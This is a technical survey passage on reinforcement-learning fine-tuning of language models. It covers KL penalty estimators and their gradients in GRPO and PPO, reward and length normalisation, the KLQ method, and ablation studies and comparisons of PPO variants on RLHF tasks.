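where the constant $\lambda_x$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Take two responses that are equally likely under the reference and have rewards that differ by 1. With $\beta=0.5$, the optimal odds are about 4 to 1, compared with 7 to 1 for $J$. With $\beta=0.02$, they are about 100 to 1, compared with $e^{50}$ to 1. At small $\beta$, GRPO's penalty therefore leaves much more probability on lower-scoring responses.

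The swapped penalty is also far larger when the policy stops producing a response. In the coverage collapse example, dropping the best response completely gave a KL divergence of only 0.18, but with the arguments swapped, the divergence is infinite. Huang, Jiang and colleagues proved their lower bound for the usual direction, so it doesn't show whether GRPO's penalty would prevent the collapse. Sampling could still make the penalty ineffective, because the policy rarely generates a response whose probability is approaching zero, so most batches would contain no example of that response to correct.

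In practice, GRPO applies the penalty token by token, which makes its objective less clear. The policy generates the text before each token, but the swapped divergence between whole responses would require that text to be sampled from the reference. Tang and Munos conclude that the resulting update is not even a partial gradient of any existing divergence between whole responses.

### Training with the four combinations

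Shah and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a verifiable reward on the 7,500 training problems of MATH, a competition mathematics dataset. They used RLOO advantages with five responses per prompt, tried $\beta$ at 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1, and averaged the final evaluations over three seeds.

With $k_1$ in the loss, Llama was unstable at every penalty coefficient except 0.1, and Qwen was unstable at some. Where Qwen stayed stable, it performed about as well as with no penalty, which is expected because the penalty's gradient averages zero. With $k_3$ in the reward, both models collapsed partly or completely at every coefficient. Shah and colleagues attribute this to high bias and variance. The direction of the bias probably contributes too, since it rewards moving away from the reference policy.

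Training with $k_3$ in the loss was stable even though its gradient is biased with respect to $J$, which counts against the view that biased gradients cause instability. The simplest explanation is that this bias doesn't harm stability, because the swapped penalty is also smallest at the reference policy and pulls the policy back towards it.

The unbiased option still scored higher. At $\beta=0.05$, Qwen scored a relative 6 per cent higher on mathematics tests with $k_1$ in the reward than with $k_3$ in the loss, and 19 per cent higher on college physics, chemistry and biology. Llama's gains were 16 and 4 per cent. In a shorter experiment, Shah and colleagues put $k_3$ in both the reward and the loss, which restores the correct gradient. That combination also beat $k_3$ in the loss alone, so the difference does not come from choosing $k_1$ as the estimate.

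This result may come partly from the strength of the penalty. Both stable combinations did better at lower $\beta$, and in a separate code-reasoning test training worked best with no penalty. The same $\beta$ also produces penalties of different strength in the two combinations. In the two-response example, the pull towards the reference is 35 per cent stronger with $k_3$ in the loss. Matching the runs by distance from the reference would separate the effect of the penalty's direction from that of its strength.

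Shah and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on number puzzles, using responses from policies that were 5, 10 or 20 updates old. All four combinations are biased in this setting. Training was again stable with $k_1$ in the reward and with $k_3$ in the loss. It was unstable with the other two combinations, and also when there was no penalty. The penalty was useful here for a different reason, because it stabilised training on outdated responses.

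Tang and Munos found a smaller difference between the stable options. When they trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on MATH with $\beta=0.001$, the correct gradient and $k_3$ in the loss reached about the same reward at a given KL divergence. They suggest that the two gradient directions nearly agree when the policy stays close to the reference. The difference was large when they trained the same model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one by minimising the KL divergence between them. The correct gradient steadily reduced the divergence, while $k_3$ in the loss reduced it only a little.

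It is unclear which case RLHF resembles. A KL divergence of 25 for a whole response is large, but over 500 tokens it averages only 0.05 per token, and at that level the two directions may nearly agree. They could differ a lot if most of the divergence comes from a few tokens.

Some evidence also favours the swapped direction. In *EMA Policy Gradient*, Zhang and Ba (2026) trained a three-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer questions with a search engine, using a moving average of the policy as the reference. They estimated the divergence in each direction more accurately by summing exactly over the 32 most probable tokens and sampling from the rest. Average accuracy over seven datasets was 42.3 per cent with the swapped direction and 36.4 per cent with the usual one. When they added a term that moves probability from the top tokens to the others, the usual direction reached 42.5 per cent.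 The benefit therefore seems to come from keeping the policy's choices varied, and GRPO's accidental penalty may provide it too.

### Penalties on later tokens

A loss that sums per-token penalties leaves out another part of the gradient, the effect of each token on later penalties. The correct weight on $\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t)$ is the sum of the log ratios from token $t$ to the end of the response, but this loss uses only the log ratio at $t$, even if the gradient for each token's penalty is correct.

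In the earlier three-token example, the log ratios were 0.5, −0.2 and 0.7, so the sums from each token onwards are 1.0, 0.5 and 0.7. A penalty applied token by token makes the second token more likely, because its own log ratio is negative, but the full gradient makes it less likely, because the third token's log ratio makes the sum positive. PPO includes these later penalties when it puts $k_1$ in each token's reward, since advantages add up later rewards.

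Researchers disagree about whether including the penalties on later tokens helps. In the imitation experiment, Tang and Munos reduced the divergence faster with the full gradient than with any token-by-token loss. Zhang and Ba recommend the token-by-token loss for reasoning, arguing that including later penalties does not help when responses are long and rewards are reliable. Their main evidence is that WARP, which penalises whole responses, scored 10.6 per cent on the search task while GRPO scored 31.2 per cent, but the two methods differ in more than their penalties.

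Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*, found that putting $k_1$ in the reward can fail badly when the algorithm normalises advantages. When they subtracted the penalty from the reward before GRPO's normalisation, training collapsed on all three Qwen3 models they tested (1.7, 4 and 30 billion parameters). For their main comparison, Shah and colleagues had used RLOO, which does not divide by the standard deviation.

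For example, suppose four correct answers each earn 1 and have penalties of 0.008, 0.010, 0.010 and 0.012 after multiplication by $\beta$. GRPO turns these differences into advantages of 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Halving $\beta$ would produce the same advantages, so $\beta$ no longer controls the strength of the penalty on prompts where every answer earns the same reward.

Yao and colleagues therefore normalise the reward first and then subtract $\beta$ times the log ratios from the current token onwards. On the 2025 AIME, their 30-billion-parameter model solved 45.2 per cent of problems at least once in 16 attempts with this method, compared with 22.0 per cent with the usual GRPO penalty. But the 4-billion-parameter model did worse with the new method, solving 42.2 per cent compared with 50.9 per cent.

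All these experiments used tasks with checkable answers or imitation of a larger model, so none of them tests whether the KL penalty serves its original purpose in RLHF, which is to keep the policy's outputs within the range that a learned reward model can score reliably.

### Dividing by the standard deviation

GRPO's normalisation changes the objective even when the penalty is correct. With large groups and no clipping, subtracting the group mean leaves the gradient of a prompt's expected reward, $\nabla\eta_x$. GRPO then divides it by $\sigma_x$, the standard deviation of the rewards that the policy earns on that prompt. The update follows

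$$\frac{\nabla\eta_x}{\sigma_x}-\beta\,\nabla\mathrm{KL}_x=\frac{1}{\sigma_x}\big(\nabla\eta_x-\beta\sigma_x\nabla\mathrm{KL}_x\big),$$

where $\mathrm{KL}_x$ stands for whichever penalty the loss applies. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, interpret $\beta\sigma_x$ as the effective penalty coefficient. The penalty becomes weaker as the policy concentrates on responses with similar scores.

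For a prompt with only two possible answers, they solve for the policy at which updates stop. With large groups, the better answer ends up with a probability of at least $1/(1+\beta^2)$, however small its advantage in reward. Suppose the reference gives each answer 50 per cent and $\beta$ is 0.04, which was the default in a popular training library. The better answer then ends up at 99.96 per cent, even if its reward is only 0.001 higher. Without the division, the same penalty would leave it at 50.6 per cent.

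If rewards are 0 or 1, it is possible to write down the objective. Let $p$ be the success rate on a prompt. The standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, and Yao and colleagues show that

$$\frac{\nabla p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}=\nabla\big(2\arcsin\sqrt p\,\big).$$

GRPO thus maximises the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt p$ instead of the average success rate. Raising $p$ from 1 to 2 per cent, or from 98 to 99 per cent, adds 0.083 to this objective, about four times the 0.020 added by raising it from 50 to 51 per cent. The effect is weaker in practice because, at a success rate of 1 per cent, 85 per cent of groups of 16 contain no correct answer and so produce no gradient.

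With a learned reward, the normalised update is generally not the gradient of any objective. The formula for binary rewards works because the standard deviation depends only on the mean. Once a prompt has three or more responses with different scores, two policies can have the same mean and different standard deviations. The policy could then go round a loop, raising its mean reward while the scores are close together and lowering it while they are spread out. Dividing by the standard deviation gives the increases more weight than the decreases, so the normalised gradient adds up to a net gain over the loop. If it were the gradient of a function, the total would be zero, because the function would have the same value at the start and end.

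As in the earlier example with rewards of 0.501 and 0.5, the division magnifies tiny gaps, and it weakens the penalty at the same time. Two groups of scores from a reward model show both effects:

| | Close scores | Spread-out scores |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards | 2.10, 2.00, 1.95, 1.95 | 5, 3, 2, 2 |
| Standard deviation | 0.061 | 1.22 |
| GRPO advantages | 1.63, 0, −0.82, −0.82 | 1.63, 0, −0.82, −0.82 |
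| RLOO advantages | 0.13, 0, −0.07, −0.07 | 2.67, 0, −1.33, −1.33 |
| Effective penalty at $\beta=0.04$ | 0.0024 | 0.049 |
| Predicted preference for the best response over the worst | 54% | 95% |

The close scores imply that people would be almost indifferent between the best and worst responses, yet GRPO gives this group as large an update as the second. It also makes the penalty 20 times weaker, relative to the reward, on the prompt where the reward is least informative. RLOO keeps the difference in scale, which matters because in the Bradley–Terry formula the size of the gap between two rewards determines how likely people are to prefer one response to the other.

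Ignoring the size of the reward gap can be reasonable. With groups of two, the advantages are always 1 and −1, so only the ranking matters. Vojnovic and Yun show that GRPO then maximises, up to constants, the probability that a response beats one from the previous policy, as predicted by the reward model. Using this win rate also stops a few extreme scores from dominating training. Experiments are needed to tell whether these benefits outweigh the extra sensitivity to small errors. Vojnovic and Yun ran no training experiments, and Yao and colleagues used verifiable rewards.

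### Dividing by the length of the response

GRPO averages the loss over the tokens of each response, which in effect divides the response's advantage by its length. Training therefore favours short correct answers over long ones and penalises long wrong answers less than short ones, so the policy can reduce the penalty for a wrong answer by making it longer. DAPO dropped this per-response averaging.

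Zichen Liu and colleagues identified this length bias in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025). Their corrected algorithm, Dr. GRPO, removes the divisions by length and by standard deviation, so the advantage is the reward minus the group mean. Vojnovic and Yun calculate that its average gradient is $1-1/G$ times the gradient of the expected reward. For a group of four, this makes the gradient 25 per cent smaller, which a higher learning rate can offset.

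The bias could last longer with a learned reward. When every answer to a mathematics problem is right, all the advantages are zero and the bias disappears. But a reward model almost always scores some responses below the group's average, even if all of them are good, so GRPO continues to penalise long below-average responses less than short ones.

### KLQ: deriving the update from the penalised objective

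KL-regularised Q-learning (KLQ) avoids these mismatches by deriving its loss from $J$. Brown and colleagues proposed it in 2025 because they considered PPO's treatment of the KL penalty ad hoc. With $k_1$ in the reward, PPO's penalty has the correct gradient at the first step on a batch, but they objected to how PPO combines the penalty with a separate clipped objective and a separately trained critic.

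Q-learning trains a network to predict $Q(s,y)$, the total reward to expect after choosing token $y$ in state $s$. With a KL penalty, the best policy for a given $Q$ is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{Q/\beta}$. Brown and colleagues turn this relation round and define $Q$ from a policy and a value estimate:

$$Q_\theta(s,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid s)}+V_\theta(s).$$

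The language model itself thus provides the action values, and it can start from the supervised model with a new output for $V_\theta$. Training minimises the squared difference between $Q_\theta$ and a target computed from the sampled rewards. The target uses the same $\lambda$-weighted sum as generalised advantage estimation, so in the version that Brown and colleagues tested, the loss for one token simplifies to

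$$\Big(\beta\log\rho_t+V_\theta(s_t)-V_{\text{old}}(s_t)-\hat A_t\Big)^2,$$

where $\hat A_t$ is PPO's own advantage estimate. If an outcome is better than expected, the loss can fall because the token becomes more likely or because the value estimate rises. The value estimate also supplies the normalising constant that APA, the earlier squared-error method, leaves out.

Brown and colleagues prove that KLQ is equivalent to a modified PPO, under idealised conditions. Let $Q_k$ be the current action values, $\pi_k$ the corresponding policy and $\mathcal{B}Q_k$ the expected target. A general version of KLQ moves only a fraction $\alpha$ of the way to the target. The exact minimiser of the squared error is the average target in each state, so

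$$Q_{k+1}=\alpha\,\mathcal{B}Q_k+(1-\alpha)\,Q_k.$$

Putting this into the formula for the best policy gives

$$\pi_{k+1}\;\propto\;\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{\mathcal{B}Q_k/\beta}\big)^{\alpha}\,\pi_k^{\,1-\alpha}.$$

This is also the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_k}\big[\rho_t\hat A_t\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})-c\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_k),\qquad c=\beta\,\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}.$$

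The last term is PPO's penalty for moving away from the previous policy, with the arguments of the divergence swapped. A smaller $\alpha$ makes the penalty stronger, and $c$ equals $\beta$ at $\alpha=0.5$.

However, Brown and colleagues set $\alpha=1$ in all their experiments, which makes $c$ zero. The tested algorithm therefore has no penalty on the size of each step, and it does not use clipping. At $\beta=0.05$, an advantage of 0.1 corresponds to a target ratio of $e^2$, or 7.4, if the value estimate does not change. PPO would stop pushing the ratio up at 1.2. KLQ's updates are limited in practice because it takes only four gradient steps per batch and never reaches the exact minimum that the proof assumes.

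The supporting convergence theorems have a similar gap. They assume a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1, in which case each round of value estimation multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma(1-\lambda)/(1-\gamma\lambda)$. At $\gamma=1$, which KLQ uses, this factor is 1, so the bound no longer shows that the error shrinks. Exact value estimation would still converge because responses have finite length, but proving this requires a different argument.

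KLQ matched PPO on the penalised reward and won more of a judge's comparisons. The experiments used Pythia-1B on two RLHF tasks, summarising Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset and answering users in the Anthropic-HH dialogues, both with learned reward models. Each run trained on 75,000 responses and took about five hours on four GPUs, and KLQ and PPO took almost the same time. KLQ used settings that other developers had tuned for PPO. KLQ sometimes lagged behind PPO during training on the dialogues, but the two methods reached similar reward-model scores at a given KL divergence.

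The judge, GPT-4o mini, preferred KLQ's responses more often at every penalty coefficient on both tasks, but the evidence is weak. Each dataset contributed only 32 prompts, with the responses to each shown to the judge in both orders, and even the 80 per cent confidence intervals were wide. With 32 independent comparisons, a win rate has a standard error of about 9 percentage points. Brown and colleagues used the same prompts at every coefficient, so the wins at different coefficients are not independent evidence.

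The KLQ paper suggests that KLQ's more principled treatment of the penalty may explain why it was preferred to PPO. The runs cannot isolate that cause, because KLQ also doesn't use clipping, trains the policy and critic with one loss, and doesn't normalise the advantages.

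## Ablation studies of PPO's components in RLHF

An ablation adds or removes one part of an algorithm and keeps the rest the same, so that a change in the result can be attributed to that part. It can show that the part matters for a particular model, dataset and settings, but not why. The effect may disappear in a larger model or under other settings. It may also be due to chance, because two runs that differ only in their random seed can produce very different results.

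### Evidence from simulated robots

The first detailed tests of PPO's components came from simulated robotics, where researchers can repeat a run many times. *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients* (Ilyas, Engstrom et al., 2018) measured how closely PPO and TRPO follow the theory behind them. Standard implementations estimate each gradient from about 2,000 actions. The paper compared these estimates with a nearly exact gradient computed from ten million actions, and the correlation was poor and sometimes zero or negative. The estimates got worse as training went on, yet the policies kept improving.

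The critic predicted its own training targets well, but on a walking task its predictions missed the true expected rewards by about 50 per cent. With batches of the usual size, using it as a baseline made the gradient only slightly less noisy. Yet in these tasks, policies trained without any baseline earned almost ten times less reward, and the small reduction in noise doesn't obviously explain such a large difference.

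Ilyas and colleagues also compared the surrogate objective with the true reward. Early in training the two mostly rose together, but later, updates that raised the surrogate often lowered the true reward. For PPO this happened even with far more data than usual, so sampling noise alone can't explain the mismatch.

In *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) examined why PPO outperforms TRPO. They found nine features in the standard PPO code that the original paper barely mentions or omits, including scaling the rewards, clipping changes in the critic's predictions, and lowering the learning rate during training. They tested all 16 combinations of four of these features on two tasks, with five seeds and a learning-rate search each time. Reward scaling, the choice of initial weights and the learning-rate schedule all had significant effects.

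They then separated these code-level details from the update rule. The table gives the average reward on three tasks, with each figure based on at least 80 trained policies.

| Update rule | Code-level details | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Yes | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| PPO | No | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| TRPO | Yes | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| TRPO | No | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |
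| PPO without clipping | Best combination found | 2,867 | 2,371 | 831 |

Most of PPO's lead over TRPO came from implementation details. On Hopper, PPO with these details scores 470 points higher than TRPO without them, and removing them from PPO eliminates 371 points of that lead. The update rule also matters, but the size and direction of its effect depend on the implementation details. On Walker2d, PPO's rule scores 56 points lower than TRPO's without the details and 242 points higher with them. On Humanoid, TRPO scores 224 points higher when both have the details. An ablation that starts from only one configuration would miss this interaction.

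When Engstrom and colleagues removed clipping from PPO, reward fell by 13 per cent on Walker2d and 6 per cent on Hopper, and did not fall on Humanoid. The loss was far larger in Schulman and colleagues' original test. One likely reason for the difference is that Engstrom and colleagues searched for new settings after removing clipping. The best learning rates they found were roughly four to eight times lower than PPO's, so smaller steps seem to have partly replaced the effect of clipping.

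Clipping also regularly failed to keep the largest probability ratio within PPO's limit, although the average KL divergence between successive policies stayed small. Clipping can't act on the first gradient step, so the optimiser's settings largely determine how far the policy moves. The divergence kept rising during training without the code-level details, but peaked halfway through and then fell when they were included.

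### Monitoring failing runs

Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, ran similar tests on language models, mostly with a seven-billion-parameter Chinese model and a learned reward. In their plain PPO runs, the reward kept rising and the training loss converged, but human judges and GPT-4 did not find the answers better. The policy had settled into a few patterns that the reward model scored too highly.

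Other measurements revealed the problem more clearly. The KL divergence from the supervised model changed sharply, the answers became longer, and their perplexity fell, which means that the policy had become more certain of its wording. Zheng and colleagues used these measurements to judge changes to PPO:

| Change | Effect on training |
|---|---|
| Reference penalty with a coefficient of 0.05 | Stable over long runs |
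| Different clipping ranges for the probability ratio | Little difference, and less stable than with the reference penalty |
| Dividing rewards by a running standard deviation | No clear benefit |
| Normalising and clipping rewards | More stable, but some settings only delayed the collapse |
| Normalising and clipping advantages | Similar to doing so for rewards, but harder to tune |
| Bonus for high entropy | Helped with the right settings, but a 10 per cent change in one threshold made training fail |
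| Limiting the overall size of the gradient | No clear difference |
| Starting the critic from the supervised model instead of the reward model | Similar final results |
| Training the critic before the policy | More stable training |
| Starting PPO without supervised fine-tuning | Severe loss of language ability |

They concluded that limits on the policy's movement, above all the reference penalty, matter most for stability. Earlier work at Anthropic found no significant effect from the penalty, but it used a coefficient of 0.001, which is 50 times smaller, so the two results are compatible. Reward scaling helped in Engstrom and colleagues' robotics tests but not here, which shows that such findings can transfer poorly.

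Zheng and colleagues combined their preferred choices into a recipe called PPO-max. It normalises and clips the rewards, adds the reference penalty and pretrains the critic. It also clips the critic's loss, limits the size of the gradient, keeps only a small store of past responses and includes the pretraining loss from PPO-ptx. A PPO-max run stayed stable for 10,000 steps. On English prompts that tested harmlessness, annotators preferred PPO-max's answers in 62 per cent of comparisons and the supervised model's in 5 per cent, and judged the rest to be ties. On helpfulness, the figures were 44 and 30 per cent.

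These preferences support the complete recipe over no reinforcement learning. They do not show which parts of PPO-max helped, because the human evaluation did not include versions with one part removed. The evidence for the individual parts is mostly training curves, and Zheng and colleagues do not state how many runs produced each curve. Small differences between the curves could therefore be due to chance.

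### Advantage normalisation, batch size and a moving reference

In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) attribute PPO's best results to normalising the advantages, using large batches, and updating the reference model as a moving average of the policy. They started with a batch size of 64 and added these changes one after another.

The dialogue model was a seven-billion-parameter Llama-2, trained with a learned reward on Anthropic's HH-RLHF data and scored with a separate reward model. The programming model was a 34-billion-parameter CodeLlama, trained with a verifiable reward of 10 for passing all test cases. The programming columns show the percentage of problems solved within five attempts on APPS and within 1,000 on CodeContest.

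| Configuration | Dialogue score | APPS, introductory | APPS, competition | CodeContest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | 0.532 | 38.6 | 3.9 | 12.0 |
| Plain PPO | 0.706 | 18.0 | 1.1 | 7.7 |
| + advantage normalisation | 0.716 | 38.1 | 4.6 | 15.4 |
| + large batch | 0.716 | 42.3 | 7.5 | 19.6 |
| + moving-average reference | 0.718 | 44.4 | 9.1 | 21.4 |

The evidence for these changes comes almost entirely from programming. There, plain PPO made the model much worse than the supervised model, and advantage normalisation recovered most of the loss. In dialogue, plain PPO raised the score by 0.174, and the three changes together added only 0.012. The dialogue model was also much smaller, so the reward type may not fully explain this difference.

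The order of the additions affects how much credit each one gets. Xu and colleagues added normalisation first, when the batch was small and the gradient noisy, and it might have helped less if they had enlarged the batch first. They argue that a moving reference helps because a fixed one can hold the policy back on difficult tasks. In RLHF, however, the reference is partly meant to hold the policy back, and the moving average added only 0.002 to the dialogue score.

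### Implementation details and random seeds

Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, reproduced OpenAI's work on TL;DR summarisation. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, using four seeds for each size and the same learning rate throughout. With GPT-3.5 as the judge, win rates against human-written summaries rose with model size, reaching nearly 80 per cent for the best 6.9-billion-parameter model.

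They describe 25 implementation details, some of which can determine whether PPO's calculations make sense at all:

- **Dropout.** This common training technique randomly switches off parts of a network. If it stays on, the same model gives a token different probabilities on each pass, so the probability ratio differs from 1 before any update.
- **Unfinished responses.** The reward model learns to score a summary only at its end-of-text token, so a summary without that token has no valid score. The code gives it a reward of −1 instead.
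- **Padding.** Many programs also use the end-of-text token to fill empty space in a batch. Training then ignores that token, and the model may never learn to stop.

Most of the list describes a working set-up and doesn't measure how much each detail contributes. For the PPO stage, Huang and colleagues ablate one detail, reward whitening, which rescales the token rewards by their standard deviation. With whitening, the summaries were shorter and won less often. Among summaries of similar length, the two versions performed about equally well, so whitening seems to have affected the win rate mainly through length.

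The whitening formula may explain the shorter summaries. It subtracts the mean reward, divides by the standard deviation and then adds the original mean back. If a 30-token summary gets a reward of 4.5 at the last token and zero at the others, the mean is 0.15 and the standard deviation is 0.81, so every token receives about 0.04 less than it would from division alone. Longer summaries would accumulate more of these deductions.

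The seeds had a much larger effect. Two of the one-billion-parameter runs reached KL divergences of about 50 and 85, although they used the same settings as the other runs of that size. They earned a higher penalised reward than the others, but GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries less than 20 per cent of the time, and some of the summaries consisted of long strings of words without spaces. Researchers who run each configuration only once could easily attribute such a failure to the component they had removed.

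### Removing bootstrapping and clipping

In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian and colleagues argue that a pretrained model needs neither clipping nor bootstrapping, which replaces the rewards that followed with the critic's later predictions. The argument depends on the model concentrating its probability on a few tokens, so they measured this in a fine-tuned Llama model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. After the first token of a response, the most probable token held about 60 per cent of the probability at each step, and the top 16 held more than 90 per cent.

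They first varied $\lambda$, which controls how much the advantage relies on bootstrapping. When they trained Llama-7B on HH with $\lambda$ at 0, 0.5, 0.95 and 1, the reward rose with every increase. This may be because the advantage formula gives the last token's temporal-difference error, which includes the reward model's score, a weight of $\lambda^k$ in the advantage of a token $k$ places earlier. At $\lambda=0.5$ the weight is 0.001 after ten tokens, so the score reaches earlier tokens almost entirely through the critic's value estimates. At $\lambda=0.95$ the weight is still 0.6 after ten tokens, but only 0.08 after 50. At $\lambda=1$ the full score reaches every token.

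In the second test, they removed clipping from both the policy and the critic, and the reward curves hardly changed. Across their models and datasets, clipping affected less than 5 per cent of the loss on average. They then set $\lambda=1$ and removed the probability ratio as well, which if anything improved performance slightly. The resulting algorithm, which they call Vanilla PG (policy gradient), still has a critic but uses it only as a baseline.

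These runs took two gradient steps per batch, so clipping could affect only the second. The test therefore shows that clipping is unnecessary when the policy barely moves between batches, but it provides little evidence about runs that reuse each batch many times.

The last change removed the critic and treated the whole response as one action. Ahmadian and colleagues' REINFORCE compares each reward with a moving average of past rewards, while RLOO compares it with the rewards of other responses to the same prompt. GPT-4 judged answers to held-out prompts against human-written summaries for TL;DR and against the dataset's preferred answers for HH. The table gives the win rates as percentages.

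| Method | TL;DR, Pythia-6.9B | HH, Pythia-6.9B | HH, Llama-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
| Vanilla PG | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
| REINFORCE with moving average | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| RLOO, two responses per prompt | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 |
| RLOO, four responses per prompt | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |

*Back to Basics* states that "Vanilla Policy Gradient REINFORCE" beats PPO by 3.2 to 20.3 per cent. That range refers to Vanilla PG, but the win rates put its gains over PPO at 2.8, 7.2 and 20.3 percentage points. REINFORCE with a moving average beats PPO by 3.1, 8.7 and 23.3 points.

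The smallest gains could be due to chance. With 1,000 test prompts, the difference between two win rates near 70 per cent has a standard error of about 2 points if the samples are independent, and this ignores variation between training runs. The gap between REINFORCE and Vanilla PG, which is at most 3 points, could also be due to chance. The results therefore support the claim that separate estimates for each token are unnecessary, but they are weak evidence that removing them improves the answers. RLOO has larger gains, but it also uses more samples per prompt.

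Ahmadian and colleagues also tested whether RLOO benefits from using every sample by comparing it with RAFT, which generates several responses to a prompt and trains only on the best one. With two responses per prompt, RLOO matched or beat RAFT's reward with four. When they added strong random noise to the reward, RAFT's performance fell more than RLOO's, because the noise often changed which response ranked first.

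### The strength of the PPO baseline

These comparisons depend on how well Ahmadian and colleagues tuned PPO, and several signs suggest that better settings could have helped. They tried only two learning rates, $10^{-6}$ and $10^{-5}$, and used the lower one, so the best value may lie below the range they searched. Zheng and colleagues used half that rate. The PPO model's answers on HH were also very short, averaging 16.5 tokens, compared with 39.1 for Vanilla PG and 60.6 for RLOO with four responses. This may reflect a training failure that tuning could fix.

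Huang and colleagues' results also suggest that PPO can do better. Their best PPO run won nearly 80 per cent of comparisons, while Ahmadian and colleagues' PPO won 67.6 per cent on the same dataset with a Pythia model of the same size. These win rates are not directly comparable, because Huang and colleagues used GPT-3.5 as the judge and Ahmadian and colleagues used GPT-4. Huang and colleagues also trained on a million responses, about three times as many.

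Weak tuning would affect the comparison between algorithms more than the tests of $\lambda$ and clipping, which compare versions of PPO with each other. Removing clipping made little difference in those tests. PPO and Vanilla PG differ in $\lambda$, clipping and the probability ratio, so much of the 20-point gap between them on Llama may come from $\lambda$. Ahmadian and colleagues do not give the $\lambda$ of their PPO baseline, but if it was below 1, raising it might have closed much of the gap. Their evidence is stronger for reducing bootstrapping than for abandoning PPO.

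### Newer results on the same parts

Several of the 2025 and 2026 experiments described earlier also test these components with learned rewards, but most change more than one thing at a time. Brown and colleagues' KLQ matched PPO's penalised reward without clipping or normalised advantages. This agrees with Ahmadian and colleagues' finding that clipping is unnecessary, and with Xu and colleagues' dialogue test, where normalisation had a small effect. But KLQ also changes the loss function, which may compensate for the lack of clipping and normalisation.

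Other results show that how each policy update is limited can matter in RLHF. Qi and colleagues' DPPO reached a higher learned reward than GRPO, and Çağatan and colleagues' smooth penalty gave a better length-controlled win rate than clipping. If clipping had been as inactive as in *Back to Basics*, replacing it should have made little difference. The importance of clipping therefore seems to depend on the training setup, including how far the policy moves on each batch.

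Newer evidence on the critic comes from long reasoning tasks, where *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (2025) attributes PPO's failures to the way the critic learns. Bootstrapping is riskier on long responses because the last token's temporal-difference error has little direct effect on the advantage estimates of early tokens. At $\lambda=0.95$, its weight 500 tokens earlier is below $10^{-11}$. The finding is consistent with the case for a high $\lambda$ in *Back to Basics*, but the paper doesn't test whether the same failure occurs with a learned reward and the much shorter answers typical of HH and TL;DR.

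## Head-to-head comparisons of PPO and its variants

Unlike an ablation, a head-to-head comparison tests which of two complete algorithms produces the better model, which is what matters to someone choosing between them. The result depends heavily on each algorithm's settings. Researchers who propose a variant know it well and have a reason to tune it, but they often run PPO with a public library's default settings.

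### The developers' own comparisons

| Variant | Main result | PPO baseline | Repeats | Evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P3O | Wins 57.0% of comparisons with PPO | trlX library | One figure | GPT-4 |
| APA | More reward than PPO for the same amount of data | trlX default settings, with a separate critic | Three seeds on HH, two on TL;DR | Reward model, and GPT-4 on one dataset |
| RTO | 27.0% on AlpacaEval 2, against 19.5% for PPO | OpenRLHF library, with normalised rewards and advantages | One figure per method | Language-model judge, corrected for length |
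| PS-PPO | Similar accuracy to methods without a critic, with 33 to 45% less time per update | None | Three runs | Answer checker, and reward models on two tasks |

*Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization* (2023) tests P3O on TL;DR summaries with a six-billion-parameter model and on HH dialogues with models of one and six billion parameters. Its main evidence is curves of the learned reward against the KL divergence from the supervised model, which are a fairer test than reward alone. On the dialogues, P3O achieved higher reward than PPO at a given divergence for both model sizes.

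The 57.0 per cent win rate is weaker evidence. P3O's developers compared the highest-reward checkpoint of each method, and at that point P3O had moved further from the supervised model than PPO had. GPT-4 also judged the version of P3O that clips the two responses jointly, whereas the curves against PPO on the dialogues come from the version that clips them separately. If GPT-4 judged responses to the same 280 test prompts used for the reward curves, the margin of error is about 6 points either way, so P3O's true win rate could be anywhere from about 51 to 63 per cent.

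*Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023) compares APA with PPO on more models, from 125 million to seven billion parameters. APA reached a higher reward than PPO on HH at all three model sizes. It also usually stayed closer to the initial model, although PPO stayed slightly closer at six billion parameters. On StackExchange questions, where the reward model was trained on users' votes, GPT-4 preferred APA's answers to PPO's.

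PPO's reward sometimes fell during these runs, especially with the smallest models. APA's developers attribute this to the adaptive KL penalty, whose coefficient rises when the policy moves beyond a target distance, so that the penalty outweighed the reward once the policy had drifted far. When they removed the penalty from the 125-million-parameter run, PPO reached a higher reward than APA, but at a much higher KL divergence. APA used a fixed coefficient, so the natural control would be PPO with one too, but the ablation compares the adaptive penalty only with no penalty, using one seed.

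The evidence from P3O and APA overlaps, because both teams started from the same supervised Pythia models for HH, used the same six-billion-parameter reward model and based PPO on trlX. If that PPO set-up was weak, both comparisons favoured the new variant. APA's developers also collected only 64 responses per iteration on HH, compared with 512 for InstructGPT. KLQ avoids the usual bias towards the new method, because its developers ran it with settings that others had tuned for PPO.

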